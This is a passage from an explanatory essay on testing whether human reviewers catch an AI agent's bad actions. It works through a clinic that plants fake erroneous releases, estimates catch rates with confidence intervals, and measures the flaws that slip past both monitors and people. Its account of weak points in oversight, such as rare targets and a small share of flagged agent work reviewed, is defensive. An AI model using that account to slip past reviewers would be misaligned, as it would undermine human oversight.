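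Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used planted commands in this way. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what AI companies' own monitoring systems flag. Anthropic's systems flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them.

Suppose the clinic plants 60 bad releases among the 1,000 genuine releases that its manager reviews in a year. Software blocks every planted release, whatever she decides. She refuses 12 of the 60, so the estimate of *h* is 20%. In the earlier example, the expected loss from bad releases was $5 per file after the agent's own checks, and asking the manager cost $0.50. At 20%, asking prevents an expected loss of $1.00 per file (20% of $5), so it is worth the $0.50.

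But 60 cases are only a sample, so the table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests.

| Planted releases | Refused | Estimate of *h* | 95% confidence interval | Value of each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 8% to 42% | $0.40 to $2.08 |
| 60 | 12 | 20% | 12% to 32% | $0.59 to $1.59 |
| 240 | 48 | 20% | 15% to 26% | $0.77 to $1.28 |

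Twenty planted releases are too few for the clinic to be confident that a request is worth the $0.50 it costs, but 60 are enough if the manager treats them as she would real ones.

She may not, because planting bad releases raises their share of the requests she sees from one in 10,000 to about 6%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people were quicker to decide that nothing was there and looked at fewer objects. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

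The confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the manager catches real problems less often than planted ones. If she caught real problems only two-thirds as often, *h* would be about 13%, with a range of 8% to 21%. The clinic could then no longer be sure that asking her was worthwhile, and planting more cases would not remove the bias.

The clinic can avoid part of this problem by continuing to plant bad releases indefinitely. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports use fictitious weapons both to improve screeners' detection and to identify poor performers. If the clinic plants 60 bad releases every year, the manager always has a reason to look, and the rate the clinic measures is closer to the rate it actually gets. At $0.50 each, the extra reviews would cost $30 a year.

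This works only if she can't tell which releases are planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that the projected weapons sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. Planted errors can also be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in research papers. The first errors were too basic to challenge the models, and making better ones required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, the deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

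The clinic could similarly plant a file that is missing the note in which the patient limited her consent, as long as the manager could find that limit elsewhere in the record. It should use invented patients and base the errors on cases the agent has missed in tests.

It should also record the results separately for each kind of error. Suppose 20 of the 60 planted files were addressed to the wrong insurer and 40 contained another patient's results. If the manager caught 12 of the wrongly addressed files and none of the others, her overall rate would still be 20%, but her approval would be useful only for catching wrong addresses. Including an occasional correct file that looks unusual would show whether she was refusing files merely because they were unfamiliar.

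Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring the whole arrangement by counting the planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the people. The clinic could put a stranger's test result into an invented patient's record and see whether it would reach the insurer. If the agent stopped 90% of such cases and the manager caught 20% of the rest, 8% would get through. The clinic could then make one change, such as giving the manager three minutes per file, and run the test again.

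*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that testing people in secret is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge their staff. It suggests responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. The manager should know that the clinic plants errors, but not which files contain them. If she keeps missing what is on page 40, the clinic should first check whether anyone could have reached that page in the time she had.
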